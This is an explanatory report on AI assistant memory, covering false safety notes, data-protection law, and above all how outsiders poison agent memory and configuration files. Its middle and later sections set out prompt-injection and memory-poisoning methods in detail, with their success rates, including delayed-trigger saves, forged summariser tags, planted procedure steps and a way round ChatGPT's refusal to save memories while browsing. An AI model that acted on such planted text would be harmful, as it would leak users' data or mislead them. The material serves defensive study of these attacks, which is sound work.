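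The opposite kind of false note makes an assistant less careful than it should be. For example, a note might wrongly describe a user as a security tester with permission to probe a company's network. If the assistant accepts the note, it treats requests it would normally question as routine work.

Provenance helps less here than it did with the supplier's instruction about copying invoices. Users are the best source for notes about their own preferences, but they have an interest in being judged trustworthy. Some of the attacks in CSTM-Bench end with a message claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised exercise and asking the reader to withdraw its alert. The reader can't verify the claim, because it arrives through the same channel as every other message. Azarafrooz therefore counts a withdrawn alert as a missed attack.

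A rule against believing such explanations would protect the alert, but it would also stop Ana from clearing herself, because her honest explanation reads the same as a dishonest one. Permissions should therefore come from a source the user can't write to, such as the operator's account records. A disputed warning should go to a person who can read the original conversation. A designer could also let stored notes add caution but never remove it. False claims of authorisation would then have no effect, though false accusations would still do harm.

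OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe any test in which someone tried to plant a false safety summary of either kind. The factuality score of 4.34 measures accuracy on ordinary conversations, and a system can do well on those and still be easy to fool.

### Privacy objections and replies

A note about suicide risk is health information, even if the person never mentioned an illness, and one about political violence could record their beliefs. Assistants already store much of this kind of information in their general memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that 52% of the memories contained psychological insights and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked, and 16% of all the memories were not directly grounded in what users said.

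In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used a language model to label a larger collection of 12,112 memories from 766 people who had donated their data. Most of the memories were mundane, but a small fraction was sensitive. Garimella argues that this fraction matters because memory persists and ChatGPT reuses it across chats.

Supporters of safety notes can reply that a narrow purpose should keep out most of this material, and the relevance score of 4.93 suggests that OpenAI's summaries stay on topic. They can also say that context sometimes clears people. In CSTM-Bench, the per-session judge raised false alarms on nine of the 14 harmless lookalikes, while the reader with 50 fragments raised them on only three. A check without history may therefore treat many more innocent people as suspects. This is a good argument, but it holds only if the notes record innocent explanations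 as carefully as alarming remarks.

People who know that an assistant keeps notes on their state of mind may also stop telling it how they feel. This would most hurt the people the notes are meant to help, and reports of human review and police referrals give them a reason to stay quiet. Even if OpenAI tells them that the summaries expire and serve only to make answers safer, frightened users can't confirm it. OpenAI tested how well ChatGPT responds when someone reveals a risk, but not whether people would keep revealing it, so the size of this effect is unknown.

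Secrecy is harder to judge, because telling everyone exactly what triggers a note would help the people it is supposed to catch. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addresses this sensibly in *How do we use profiling tools fairly and transparently?* A service must tell users that it profiles them, why, how long it keeps the results and what rights they have. It can weigh further disclosure against the risk that malicious users will get around the tool. On this view, a company must disclose that it keeps notes but may keep its thresholds secret.

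Users can't correct a note they can't see, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain whether they can read, dispute or delete a safety summary about themselves. The company's plans for business customers are clearer. *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. OpenAI receives a limited signal indicating the type of activity, and the customer can investigate the alert in its own records and appeal. This works because the customer holds the evidence, whereas someone using ChatGPT at home may not even know that a summary exists.

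The wording of a note affects how easily anyone can correct it. A reviewer can check "On 3 May the user wrote that they wanted to hurt their brother" against the conversation, and may find that the user was quoting a film, but has nothing specific to look up for "The user is violent." Dangerous people will also file appeals, so someone has to read them, but 1,090 marks among a million users is manageable.

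### What data-protection law requires

Automated guesses about a person's health, interests, reliability or behaviour count as profiling under European and British law. The ICO's *Profiling tools for online safety* (2025) applies the UK rules to safety systems. The guidance is for services where users interact, such as games and social networks, so it may not directly cover a private assistant, although the underlying law on personal data is broader.

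The law still applies to a note that the service deletes quickly. The ICO guidance chapter *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* treats even a one-off evaluation as profiling, including when the service deletes the result afterwards. A short retention period therefore reduces the harm a safety note can do but leaves the company with the same basic duties.

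The same chapter covers inferences about special categories of data, such as health, political opinions and religious beliefs, which get stronger protection. A service is processing such data if it intends to infer one of these things, or to treat someone differently because of the inference, "whether or not the inference is correct". An accidental inference that the service doesn't act on is unlikely to count. Information about crime has separate protection, which can cover mere suspicion. A summary saying that someone may be suicidal would probably count as health data, and one saying that they may attack a neighbour could count as criminal-offence data.

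The company then needs a legal ground. According to the ICO's *How do we use profiling tools lawfully?*, the most likely grounds are a legal obligation and the company's legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, the company has to identify the interest, show that the profiling is necessary for it, and weigh it against the user's rights. It can't use this ground if a less intrusive method could reasonably achieve the same result. Consent is rarely suitable because services are unlikely to give users a free choice about safety profiling.

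Processing special-category data requires a further condition, most likely one based on substantial public interest, such as protecting people at risk or preventing or detecting unlawful acts. A short-lived note about suicide risk fits these conditions fairly well. A general record of how honest a user seems would be much harder to justify.

Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In the EU, these rules are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of such decisions.

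Britain has since loosened its version with new Articles 22A–22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that the rules are still stricter for special-category data, which many safety notes would contain. Automatically closing someone's account might count as a significant effect in the legal sense, but a gentler reply from ChatGPT probably wouldn't.

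People can also ask to see the data a company holds on them. According to BCLP's *Meeting the demands of overlapping regulatory requirements*, the ICO's profiling guidance may extend this right to a profiling tool's outputs and to records of the moderation decisions that followed. Ana might then be able to obtain the guess about her accounts, if she knew to ask.

Spain's regulator addressed agents more directly in February 2026, when it published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. The law firm Pearl Cohen lists its measures for controlling memory: separate compartments, cleaning the contents and strict retention periods. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* notes that this is guidance rather than an enforcement ruling. A separate compartment would suit safety notes, since a note about a user's personal crisis shouldn't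 turn up when they ask for help with a job application.

Ana's invoicing assistant would probably fail the necessity test. If the firm is worried about fraud, it can check the accounting software for who changed which invoice and when. This is less intrusive and far more reliable than a language model's guess about why someone made a change. The assistant should keep no notes on Ana's intent.

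## How outsiders get false content into memory and configuration

The supplier who planted a sentence in Ana's memory had no access to the store and needed only to send an email.

Dash and colleagues analysed an outside attacker who can't read or edit the memory, change the agent's standing instructions or write messages as the user, and who doesn't know which model the agent runs on. The attacker has to get the agent to save something, control what it saves, and get a later session to retrieve it.

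### Four ways into the store

Dash and colleagues identify four routes, which they call write channels, that differ in what triggers a write and in who or what decides its content. They also list nine design weaknesses that leave the channels open. Two affect nearly every write: all of an agent's sources share one context window, and nothing checks a note between the decision to save it and the save itself.

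The simplest channel is an explicit instruction to remember something, which the agent saves as given. The instruction both triggers the write and supplies the content, so the model uses little judgement. Because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, a request in a supplier's email can work as if Ana had typed it, which is how her third note got into the store. In a delayed version, the supplier's text asks for the save only if Ana later gives some ordinary reply, such as agreeing to hear more. The latest message in the conversation is then Ana's, so she appears to have approved the write.

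Many agents also have a standing write policy, a general instruction from the developer to save whatever seems relevant or important. Any text the agent reads can then trigger a write without a request to remember it, and the model decides what to keep. Such policies are usually vague, and models are bad at tracking which source a statement came from when several share a context. The supplier could therefore leave out the command and mention in passing, as if it were settled practice, that Ana's firm copies its invoices to them. The assistant might save this as a relevant fact about invoicing. The supplier could also imitate the assistant's own records of past tasks and describe an earlier month when somebody supposedly handled the invoices this way without trouble. The assistant might then store the story as its own experience.

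The software triggers compaction without a command or a policy when the context window fills up or the session ends. The compaction prompt and the summarising model determine what the summary contains. These prompts rarely include an instruction to separate the user's words from a stranger's, and the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. The supplier could send a long statement of account that makes the same claim in several places, worded differently each time. A long enough attachment can also fill the window and trigger compaction while the claim is still in it.

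Some agents, including HERMES, turn completed tasks into stored procedures. A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a success can trigger this. The agent decides whether the task is worth storing, and nothing inspects the procedure before it becomes a file. Suppose Ana's assistant could do this, and the supplier answered a question about a bounced invoice with steps for resubmitting it, one of which sent the supplier a copy. The assistant follows the steps, the invoice goes through, and the whole list becomes its procedure for bounced invoices. Agents that refine their own procedures make this worse, because they treat every run without an error as confirmation of all the steps, and later steps can come to depend on the planted one.

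Unlike an explicit instruction, a false fact or an invented success story does not have to contain anything that looks like a command. It reads like ordinary business correspondence, which is one reason prompt injection filters catch only some of these attacks.

### How often it works

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks of six kinds, to measure success rates. In each test, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an email or checking a calendar, and the material for the task contains the planted text. After the session, a second model inspects the memory store and judges whether any entry contains the attacker's instruction, even if reworded. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that leave such an entry. The agent then gets a related question in a new session. The retrieval success rate is the share of planted entries that affect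 what the agent does or says in that second session.

The researchers ran the benchmark on OpenClaw and HERMES with default settings. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Kind of attack | Channel | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember | Explicit instruction | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | Explicit instruction | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
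| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | Standing policy | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented past success | Standing policy | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Planted step in a procedure | Experience to procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Across the two agents, the average attack success rate was 50.46% and the average retrieval success rate was 41.05%, but neither average describes either agent well. Because the retrieval rate counts only notes that the agent saved, multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that changed later behaviour. Averaging this product across the kinds of attack gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

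Since the model was the same, this gap must come from the surrounding software and its instructions. HERMES has a more permissive write policy, and its memory reaches the compaction limit at 2,200 characters. Its snapshot also brings back every saved note without a search. The effect of the write policy is clearest for the plausible false fact, which HERMES saved in 65% of cases and OpenClaw in 8%.

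On OpenClaw, making the command wait for the user's reply raised the share of notes that were saved from 18% to 68%. But those notes influenced later sessions less often, so the two versions changed later behaviour in roughly the same share of attempts (9% and 8%). A builder who checked only the saved notes would overestimate how much more dangerous the delayed command is.

These rates are for a single attempt, and a supplier can send an email every week. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of changing the agent's behaviour, the chance that at least one of 20 emails would succeed is

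$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because an agent that ignores one email will probably ignore a similar one. But both agents' code is public, so an attacker could test attacks on a private copy until one worked. MPBench's attacks came from templates that a language model filled in, without that kind of tuning.

The tests also simplify how the planted text arrives. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers pasted it beside the user's request, labelled it as external data and told the agent not to trust it. A real agent would fetch the text itself, perhaps with no such warning. Real rates could therefore be higher or lower, and other models might behave quite differently, so the 5% and 43% rates are better evidence about the two designs than about any particular user's risk.

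### When several people share a store

If Ana and her colleague Tom shared a memory store, either could poison the other's sessions just by using the agent normally. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this attack called MINJA.

The attack targets an agent that learns from examples. The agent's memory can store each completed request with the reasoning used to answer it. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar old ones and imitates their reasoning. The attacker picks a victim term, such as one patient's number, and a target term, such as another patient's number. The attacker wants any later question about the first patient to return the second patient's data, which could lead to someone being given the wrong medicine.

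1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a remark that this patient's data has moved to the second patient's record.
2. The agent accepts the remark, states the supposed move at the start of its reasoning and looks up the second patient. The attacker gives positive feedback, and the agent saves the exchange.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter remark. The agent has the earlier exchange as an example and reasons the same way.
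4. After several rounds the remark is gone. The store now contains a normal-looking question about the first patient, with reasoning that leads to the second.

When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves this record as a worked example. The gradual shortening matters because the agent retrieves records by similarity, and a question without an odd remark is closer to what a doctor would type.

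Dong and colleagues tried MINJA on a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of the victims' requests then produced the attacker's reasoning.

MINJA depends on users sharing a memory store. Dong and colleagues point to several research agents that have one, and to ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. The ChatGPT example is poor, because the setting lets OpenAI train on conversations but doesn't put one user's memories in another user's chats. If each user's memories are separate, an attacker would first have to take over the victim's account. MINJA is therefore mainly a problem for workplace agents, where colleagues benefit from each other's past tasks.

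The attack's success also depends on what the memory store already contains. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical-records agent, using one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false remark. In the baseline, the store was empty before the attack. They then added six genuine records, two of them about the victim, and varied how many records the agent retrieved for each question. The table shows how often the agent returned the wrong patient's data.

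| Store before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records were enough to stop most of the attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, the genuine records about the victim were more similar to the new question than the planted ones, so they pushed the planted ones out of the top three retrieved. Llama still accepted nearly all the planted records but followed the genuine examples. Retrieving more records made the agents vulnerable again because both kinds could be included. Increasing the number of planted queries from two to four made little difference on its own.

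Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital's store would contain millions of records, which would make the attack very hard. This is only partly reassuring, because planted records compete just with the genuine records that resemble the victim's question, and even an enormous store may have very few of those for a patient who arrived yesterday. The agent in this test measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, and a system that compares meanings might rank the records differently. Still, the result suggests that a shared store is most vulnerable when it is new, and that a builder can reduce the risk by filling it with checked examples before opening it to users.

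Newer attacks may be harder to crowd out. *MemIncept*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the single planted record with a set of harmless-looking queries that mislead the agent only in combination. An optimisation procedure keeps the queries close to what victims are likely to ask, so that the agent will retrieve them. The paper reports that the attack succeeds much more often than single-record attacks, and that filters and human reviewers have trouble spotting the queries. Sunil and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack.

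### Configuration files

If the assistant searches its memory for relevant notes, a planted note in Ana's store may never come up again when her requests are about something else. A configuration file loads every time, so a planted line in it reaches the model whatever the request. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) reports that Cursor, an AI code editor, puts its rule files at the very start of the model's context. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that the content of AGENTS.md, a format several agents share, stays in the prompt until the work is done.

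The content also carries more authority. The software labels each part of the context with a role. OpenAI's five roles, from highest authority to lowest, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A web page that the agent has just fetched gets the tool role. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied how 12 agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, assign these roles. They found that an attacker can use a web page or tool result to make the agent copy text into a file that the software later loads with a higher role. The text is the same, but its higher role gives the model a reason to obey it. The text also lasts longer, because a tool result disappears when the session ends, while a file can affect every session in a project, or every project on the computer.

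Li and colleagues demonstrated attacks on all 12 agents, some of them running recent models such as GPT-5.5, and found 282 vulnerable sources of context. These demonstrations show that attacks are possible but don't measure how often they would succeed. The researchers reported the problems to all the vendors or maintainers, and the makers of some agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI, released new versions to reduce the threat.

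OpenClaw loads the files that define its identity and tools with the highest role, and its daily memory notes one level lower. So an attacker who can choose where to plant a sentence would do better to put it in the identity or tool files.

Configuration files are usually stored in a project's repository, the shared folder that holds its code and history, so everyone who copies the project also gets the instructions. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, found that all the agents it examined kept rule files in the workspace, so anyone who supplies the workspace can also supply the rules. Li and colleagues describe a maintainer who asks Gemini CLI to review a stranger's proposed change. The agent searches the project's subfolders for instruction files and loads one that came with the change. The stranger's instructions can then influence the review, even if the maintainer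 later rejects the change.

Something similar could happen to Ana if a designer sent her firm a folder of new invoice templates with an instruction file in it. If her assistant worked like these coding agents, it would load the file when it opened the folder. Nothing would be saved to memory, so a check on memory writes wouldn't detect the file.

Several documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve such files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk found that an installed skill can write hostile lines into AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The lines remain after the user removes the skill, and the agent can't tell them from lines the user wrote.

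Other cases concern settings files, which the surrounding program applies directly, so the attack doesn't depend on the model's response at that stage. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes two that Check Point Research found in Claude Code. In one, CVE-2026-21852, a project's settings could redirect all the agent's traffic, including its authentication tokens, to an attacker's server. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists two others in Cursor. In CVE-2025-59944, Cursor's protection for a sensitive settings file was case-sensitive, so on file systems that ignore case, a prompt injection could overwrite the file by capitalising its name differently, and then run the attacker's code. In CVE-2025-54130, Cursor let the agent create certain new settings files without asking, which could also allow an attacker to run code. All of these are reported weaknesses, and criminals may not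 have used them.

A project's configuration file is easier to audit than a memory store because it is plain text and version control shows who changed each line and when. A memory store fills up through automatic writes that often nobody reads. But version control protects only files in the repository, and Li and colleagues found that agents also load less well-known files from the user's home folder. Codex, for example, reads a memory summary there. The user's coworkers never review these files, which can apply to every project the user opens.

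Memory and configuration also overlap. The memory snapshot in HERMES is in effect a configuration file that the agent writes for itself. Coding agents can also draft the first version of AGENTS.md by inspecting the repository, so text there can become a standing instruction. The benefit of automatic drafting seems small. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which automatically generated files didn't improve agents' task success and human-written ones helped only marginally. On that evidence, people should write these files themselves and keep them short.

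### Demonstrations on real products

Attacks on commercial assistants go back to 2024, when Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, began testing ChatGPT's new memory feature. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes how he planted memories through a connected Google document and an uploaded image. Web pages were harder, because ChatGPT at first refused to save anything while browsing. He got past this a few times with a page that requested an image as well as a memory. He could create dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones. ChatGPT did display a notice that it had updated its memory, so an attentive user could have noticed the change. OpenAI closed his report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

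Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows a web page planting an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made the Mac application send the user's later conversations to the researcher's server. The application did this by loading an invisible image whose address contained the conversation text. OpenAI blocked this method of sending data in September 2024, but websites and documents could still plant memories at that point.

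Google had given Gemini a better defence, which generally kept it from using its memory tool while it was processing untrusted material. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025), Rehberger gets around this with a command that takes effect only after the user replies. He asked Gemini to summarise a document, and hidden text in the document made Gemini add a conditional instruction to the summary, followed by a friendly question. When he answered the question, Gemini saved the false facts as if he had asked it to. In MPBench, this kind of attack succeeded against OpenClaw more often than any other.

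Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. The victim has to open a hostile document and then keep chatting, and Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. But people often open documents from strangers, and answering yes to an assistant's question is hardly careless. I would put more weight on the notice, since it lets the user delete the false memory immediately.

*Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a study that demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's assistants. The attacks arrived through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and permanent memory poisoning was one of five threat classes. Nelson, in *ChatGPT's memory feature supercharges prompt injection*, reports that the security company Radware later combined ChatGPT's memory with the chatbot's links to outside services.

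Rehberger's attacks all go through the explicit-instruction channel. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack through compaction in October 2025. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents and gave each user a separate memory. When a session ends, the service has a model summarise the conversation and puts the summary into the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

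In the demonstration, the victim asks the assistant to read a web page. The page contains hidden text aimed at the model that will summarise the conversation. Bedrock encloses the conversation in tags. The hidden text includes forged copies of these tags, so that part of the text appears to belong to the summariser's own instructions. The assistant answers the victim normally because the hidden text has nothing to do with the question. When the session ends, the summariser saves the attacker's instructions under an invented topic heading. Days later, the victim books another trip. The assistant makes the booking correctly and also sends the details to the attacker's server.

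Bedrock's default summary prompt told the model to put the user's goals and the assistant's actions under separate headings, but it also told the model never to forget any detail. The separate headings didn't keep an outsider's text out of the summary.

Unit 42 used the default prompts and left Bedrock's optional filters off. Amazon replied that switching on its protection against prompt attacks easily mitigates such concerns, and Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections would stop this particular attack. It remains unclear whether a differently written page would get past them. Unit 42 also reports no success rate, so we don't know how reliable the attack is even without the filters.

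### Attempts in the wild

The best evidence of use outside research comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites. The button opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses, not hackers or scammers, in fields that included health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. Free tools generate the links, and the makers advertise these tools as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

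These figures measure attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. So the number of poisoned memories could be large or close to zero.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that most demonstrations of memory poisoning still come from researchers and that attackers aren't using it widely yet. This fits Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals. Marketers risk less because a line praising their own company looks more like advertising than a crime, and they have a reason to get it into as many assistants as possible.

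Dash and colleagues assume that an attacker can't put words in the user's own messages, but these buttons do so by pre-filling a request. MPBench's success rates therefore don't apply to them. A record of provenance could also be wrong. If Ana clicks such a button on a blog about invoicing software, her assistant may save a note that she trusts the software's maker, with Ana listed as the source.

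## How far a false memory reaches into later sessions

A false note in Ana's store does nothing by itself. For her invoices to reach the supplier, the assistant has to save the note in session 3, the software has to retrieve it in session 5, and the model has to act on it. The chance that an attack gets through all three steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

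Suppose an assistant saves 90% of an attacker's notes, later sessions retrieve half of the saved notes, and the model acts on a fifth of the retrieved notes. The attack succeeds 9% of the time, but researchers could truthfully report 90%, 50%, 20% or 9%, depending on what they measured. Such differences in measurement are one of the main reasons published rates for memory poisoning range from under 10% to nearly 100%.

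### One planted text, followed for up to 60 sessions

Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo to measure these steps separately while an agent keeps working. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks that the agent does in separate sessions with one shared memory. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one of these domains, and another 31 mix domains. The last 31 repeat the mixed tasks after a long history of ordinary conversations has been loaded into memory.

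In the first session, the researchers attach hostile text to one result the agent reads, such as an email. The text contains a request for an action that is easy to check for later, such as transferring $10 to a particular account, sending a set message to a stranger or recommending a certain hotel. The researchers plant nothing after that, so the text can influence later tasks only through memory.

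The researchers ran the agent on GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta keeps a small core memory in every context and searches for the rest. Mem0 extracts separate facts. Memora also extracts facts and links them to the sessions they came from. The table shows the results for the 93 single-domain trajectories.

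| Memory system | Trajectories in which it stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attack | Trajectories with at least one later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

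With A-MEM, 89.84% of later tasks retrieved the text, and the agent carried out the attack in 23.39% of those tasks:

$$0.8984 \times 0.2339 \approx 0.210.$$

This gives the 21% in the table. Storage isn't a separate factor here because Yang and colleagues measure retrieval across all later tasks, including those in trajectories where the system had stored nothing.

The storage rate is a poor guide to how many later tasks an attack reaches. A-MEM and Graphiti both stored the hostile text in over 98% of trajectories, but attacks reached nearly three times as many later tasks with A-MEM as with Graphiti. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returns facts about relations, and those facts left the text out. By contrast, a Memora search that finds a harmless fact can also return the session linked to it, including the hostile text. The storage rate also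 includes cases where only part of the instruction survived.

Once the text was in the context, the agent acted on it 14% of the time with Mem0 and 23–24% of the time with the other four systems. The differences among those four therefore came almost entirely from retrieval.

Better wording can make the agent more likely to comply. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a description of each memory system and had it repeatedly rewrite the attack text, using feedback from separate practice tasks. With A-MEM, retrieval barely changed, but the agent acted on 47% of retrievals, up from 23%, and attacks reached 44% of later tasks. With Letta, the share of later tasks reached rose from 15% to 46%. With Graphiti, attacks still reached only 9% of later tasks.

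Some of the optimised texts also had more effect later than when the agent first read them. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attack in 19% of first sessions and 44% of later tasks, so testing only the first session would miss most of the damage.

### Originals and copies

A hostile text can reappear through persistence or propagation. In persistence, the entry from the first session is still in the store and a later session retrieves it. In propagation, the text has spread to other entries, either because later sessions produced new ones or because the memory system rewrote a harmless one. For example, a later summary that treats the invoice copies as the firm's normal practice would give Ana's store a second note in the supplier's favour.

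With the original wording, 60–82% of the tasks that retrieved hostile content retrieved only the entries from the first session, 13–32% retrieved both those entries and copies, and 1–8% retrieved only copies. After optimisation, copies appeared in 54% of such tasks with Letta, up from 23%, and in 63% with A-MEM, up from 40%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating an instruction across several entries can make it look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. A successful attack also creates copies, so a store may contain many copies because the attack was already working.

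Deleting the supplier's original note might not remove the instruction from Ana's store, because copies may remain. With A-MEM and the optimised texts, in 13% of the tasks where the agent retrieved hostile content, it retrieved only copies and not the original.

### Fifty sessions of ordinary history

The agents in these tests began with an empty memory, whereas an assistant that someone has used for months has a full one. To test the effect of a full memory, Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, or roughly 500 messages, before the first task. They then ran the 31 mixed-domain trajectories with each of four attack goals, for 124 runs per memory system. The table compares these runs with runs of the same tasks without the history.

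| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Later tasks with an attack | Runs with at least one later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

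The history weakened the attack mainly because more notes competed for a few places in the search results. With A-MEM and Memora, retrieval of the attack text fell by about 30 percentage points, but once the agent had retrieved the text, it acted on it about as often as before, roughly 12% of the time. The six genuine patient records in Sunil and colleagues' experiment crowded out planted ones in much the same way.

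Attacks on Letta stopped working completely, even though 8% of later tasks still retrieved some of the attack text. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories may have affected what Letta put into its core memory, which it loads every time. Outside core memory, the attack text would be loaded only when a search found it, like any other note.

A fuller memory doesn't protect every system, though. In another test, planting the optimised texts halfway through the single-domain trajectories instead of at the start cut the share of later tasks with an attack from 46% to 7% with Letta but raised it from 21% to 25% with Mem0.

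Memora's rate of 5.32% per task, with the history loaded, may sound tolerable. But each run had about 21 later tasks on average, so the average number of attacks per run was

$$21 \times 0.0532 \approx 1.1.$$

These attacks occurred in 56 of the 124 runs (45.16%), with an average of about two and a half per affected run. If every later task had carried an independent 5.32% risk, about 59% of the runs would have had at least one attack. The actual share was lower because the attacks clustered, so a text that had worked once in a run was more likely to work again in that run.

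A company that monitors individual tasks would see a problem in about one in 19. Ana cares more about whether the supplier ever receives her invoices, so the relevant figure for her is 45%.

### False memories that wait for the right question

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from *PersistBench*, examines "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document causes an assistant to save a false statement about its user. The statement has little effect until a later conversation touches on the subject.

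The researchers used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory, such as an invented favourite brand or health condition, was meant to change what the assistant tells the user. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads files.

To prepare the attack, one model writes a reusable text that can carry any false memory, and a second model studies the failures and suggests improvements. Another step rewords the memory itself so that later searches are more likely to find it. Let $m$ be the wording, $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ the questions the attacker expects the user to ask, and $e$ the step in vector search that turns text into numbers. The attacker looks for the wording with the highest value of

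$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(e(m), e(q_i)\big),$$

which is the average similarity between the memory and the expected questions. This requires no access to the user's store, only a good guess about future questions. Ana's supplier can safely guess that she will ask about invoices.

The next table shows how often each assistant saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory tool, and how often it used the memory once the memory was in the context of a related request.

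| Model | Saved: aimed at replies | Saved: aimed at actions | Used: aimed at replies | Used: aimed at actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

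Sonnet's 6.5% is 13 of 200, although the paper's text gives 15. Either number is too small for a good test of retrieval and use, so the researchers first placed false memories in the store themselves. Sonnet's 60% in the last column is therefore mostly based on memories it would not have saved.

A model that resists false memories at one step may not resist them at another. GPT-5.4 saved almost every memory meant to influence its replies but used fewer of them than any other model tested.

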